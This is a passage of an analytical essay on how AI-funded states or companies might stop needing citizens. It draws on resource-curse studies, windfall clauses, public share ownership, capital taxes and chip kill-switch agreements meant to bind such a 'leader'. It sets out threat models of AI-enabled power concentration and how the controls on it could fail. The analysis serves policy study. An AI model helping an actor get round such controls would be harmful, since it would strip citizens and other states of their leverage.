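*The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had one autocratic ruler for decades, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

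Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to neglect their people unless they fear losing power. They found that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Omanis therefore had some bargaining power even though the state didn't depend on their taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that rulers can go back to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. If that is right, a state funded by AI would be more likely to resemble Equatorial Guinea than Oman.

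The source of a government's revenue doesn't alone determine how it treats people. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives some hope to countries that enter an intelligence explosion with strong institutions. But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work and pay most of its taxes, so Norway's success doesn't show what would happen if the state needed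 neither their work nor their taxes.

Welfare payments could even weaken citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI's income reaches people only through the government, the government gains economic power over them. Citizens who angered the government might then risk losing their income, whereas today a government risks losing its own income if it angers taxpayers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most citizens could lose influence, but probably not everyone. Some people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any income of AI systems at rates above 50%. If AI advisers were truthful, they would warn the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies that they were about to lose power, and a group that small could cooperate to prevent it. The essay therefore predicts that power would end up with a small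 elite. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it doesn't show why the elite would bargain with the rest of society.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes people weaker but ignore feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise lead to mass protests or new laws long before AI can do every job, while strikes still work.

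Jedlička supports this with historical analogies, which show that people can resist a technology but not that they would succeed this time. Both critics were also responding to gradual scenarios. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will act then. In a sudden explosion, voters might have only one election in which to act.

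### Agreements made in advance

Since most of these sources of power fade, people might do best to trade them early for a lasting claim on the leader's wealth. But the claim would last only if the leader kept honouring it after no longer needing anyone's cooperation.

One proposal is a windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promises 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $100 trillion a year and the company makes $5 trillion, it owes $800 billion, or about $100 for each person in the world.

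Companies can make this promise cheaply while such profits seem unlikely, but the temptation to break it grows with the amount they owe. If breaking the promise would cost $300 billion in fines and lost business, a company would pay $100 billion but might not pay $800 billion. A leader that made everything for its own use might also report no profits and so owe nothing.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. *The Intelligence Curse* noted that the company was already trying to remove the cap. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and the state attorneys general who could have sued to stop it chose not to. A company can therefore end such a promise by agreement, without having to break it.

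A government could instead buy shares in AI companies for a public fund. A fund that owned 20% of a company would have a 20% share of whatever the company became worth, and it could vote on how the company was run. Company law would protect the fund as it does other shareholders, who would also want the law to survive. But managers could refuse to pay dividends, and if they controlled the AI and the courts couldn't stop them, the shares might be worthless.

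Public ownership also gives the government a reason to protect the company's monopoly, because higher prices raise the value of its shares. Public ownership helps only the people whose government owns the fund. Other countries could buy shares while they were still affordable, but they would then depend on the leading country's courts to recognise their ownership. Giving shares directly to citizens would reduce the government's power over them, but poor people might sell theirs early.

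Governments could tax capital without the company's consent. *Position* argues that they should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. But a later government could still repeal the tax. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't, which would give it a reason to lower the tax.

The tax office also has to be able to measure and collect what the leader owes. A sales tax would raise nothing from a leader that had stopped selling. A tax on computing could cover work the leader did for itself, but only if inspectors could check its data centres. Tax collection relies on the state's ability to seize property from those who don't pay, so a leader stronger than the state would pay only if it chose to. If the leader were the state, it would be taxing itself.

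An agreement might last longer if outsiders controlled something physical that the leader needed. Suppose the leader spread its chips equally across five countries, including its own, and each country could switch off the chips on its territory. If the leader broke the agreement, the other four could cut off 80% of its computing power without going to court. This would protect them until the leader built enough new chips at home. The agreement would therefore also have to limit new chips in the leader's country, and the other countries would need to place inspectors there while they could still insist on it.
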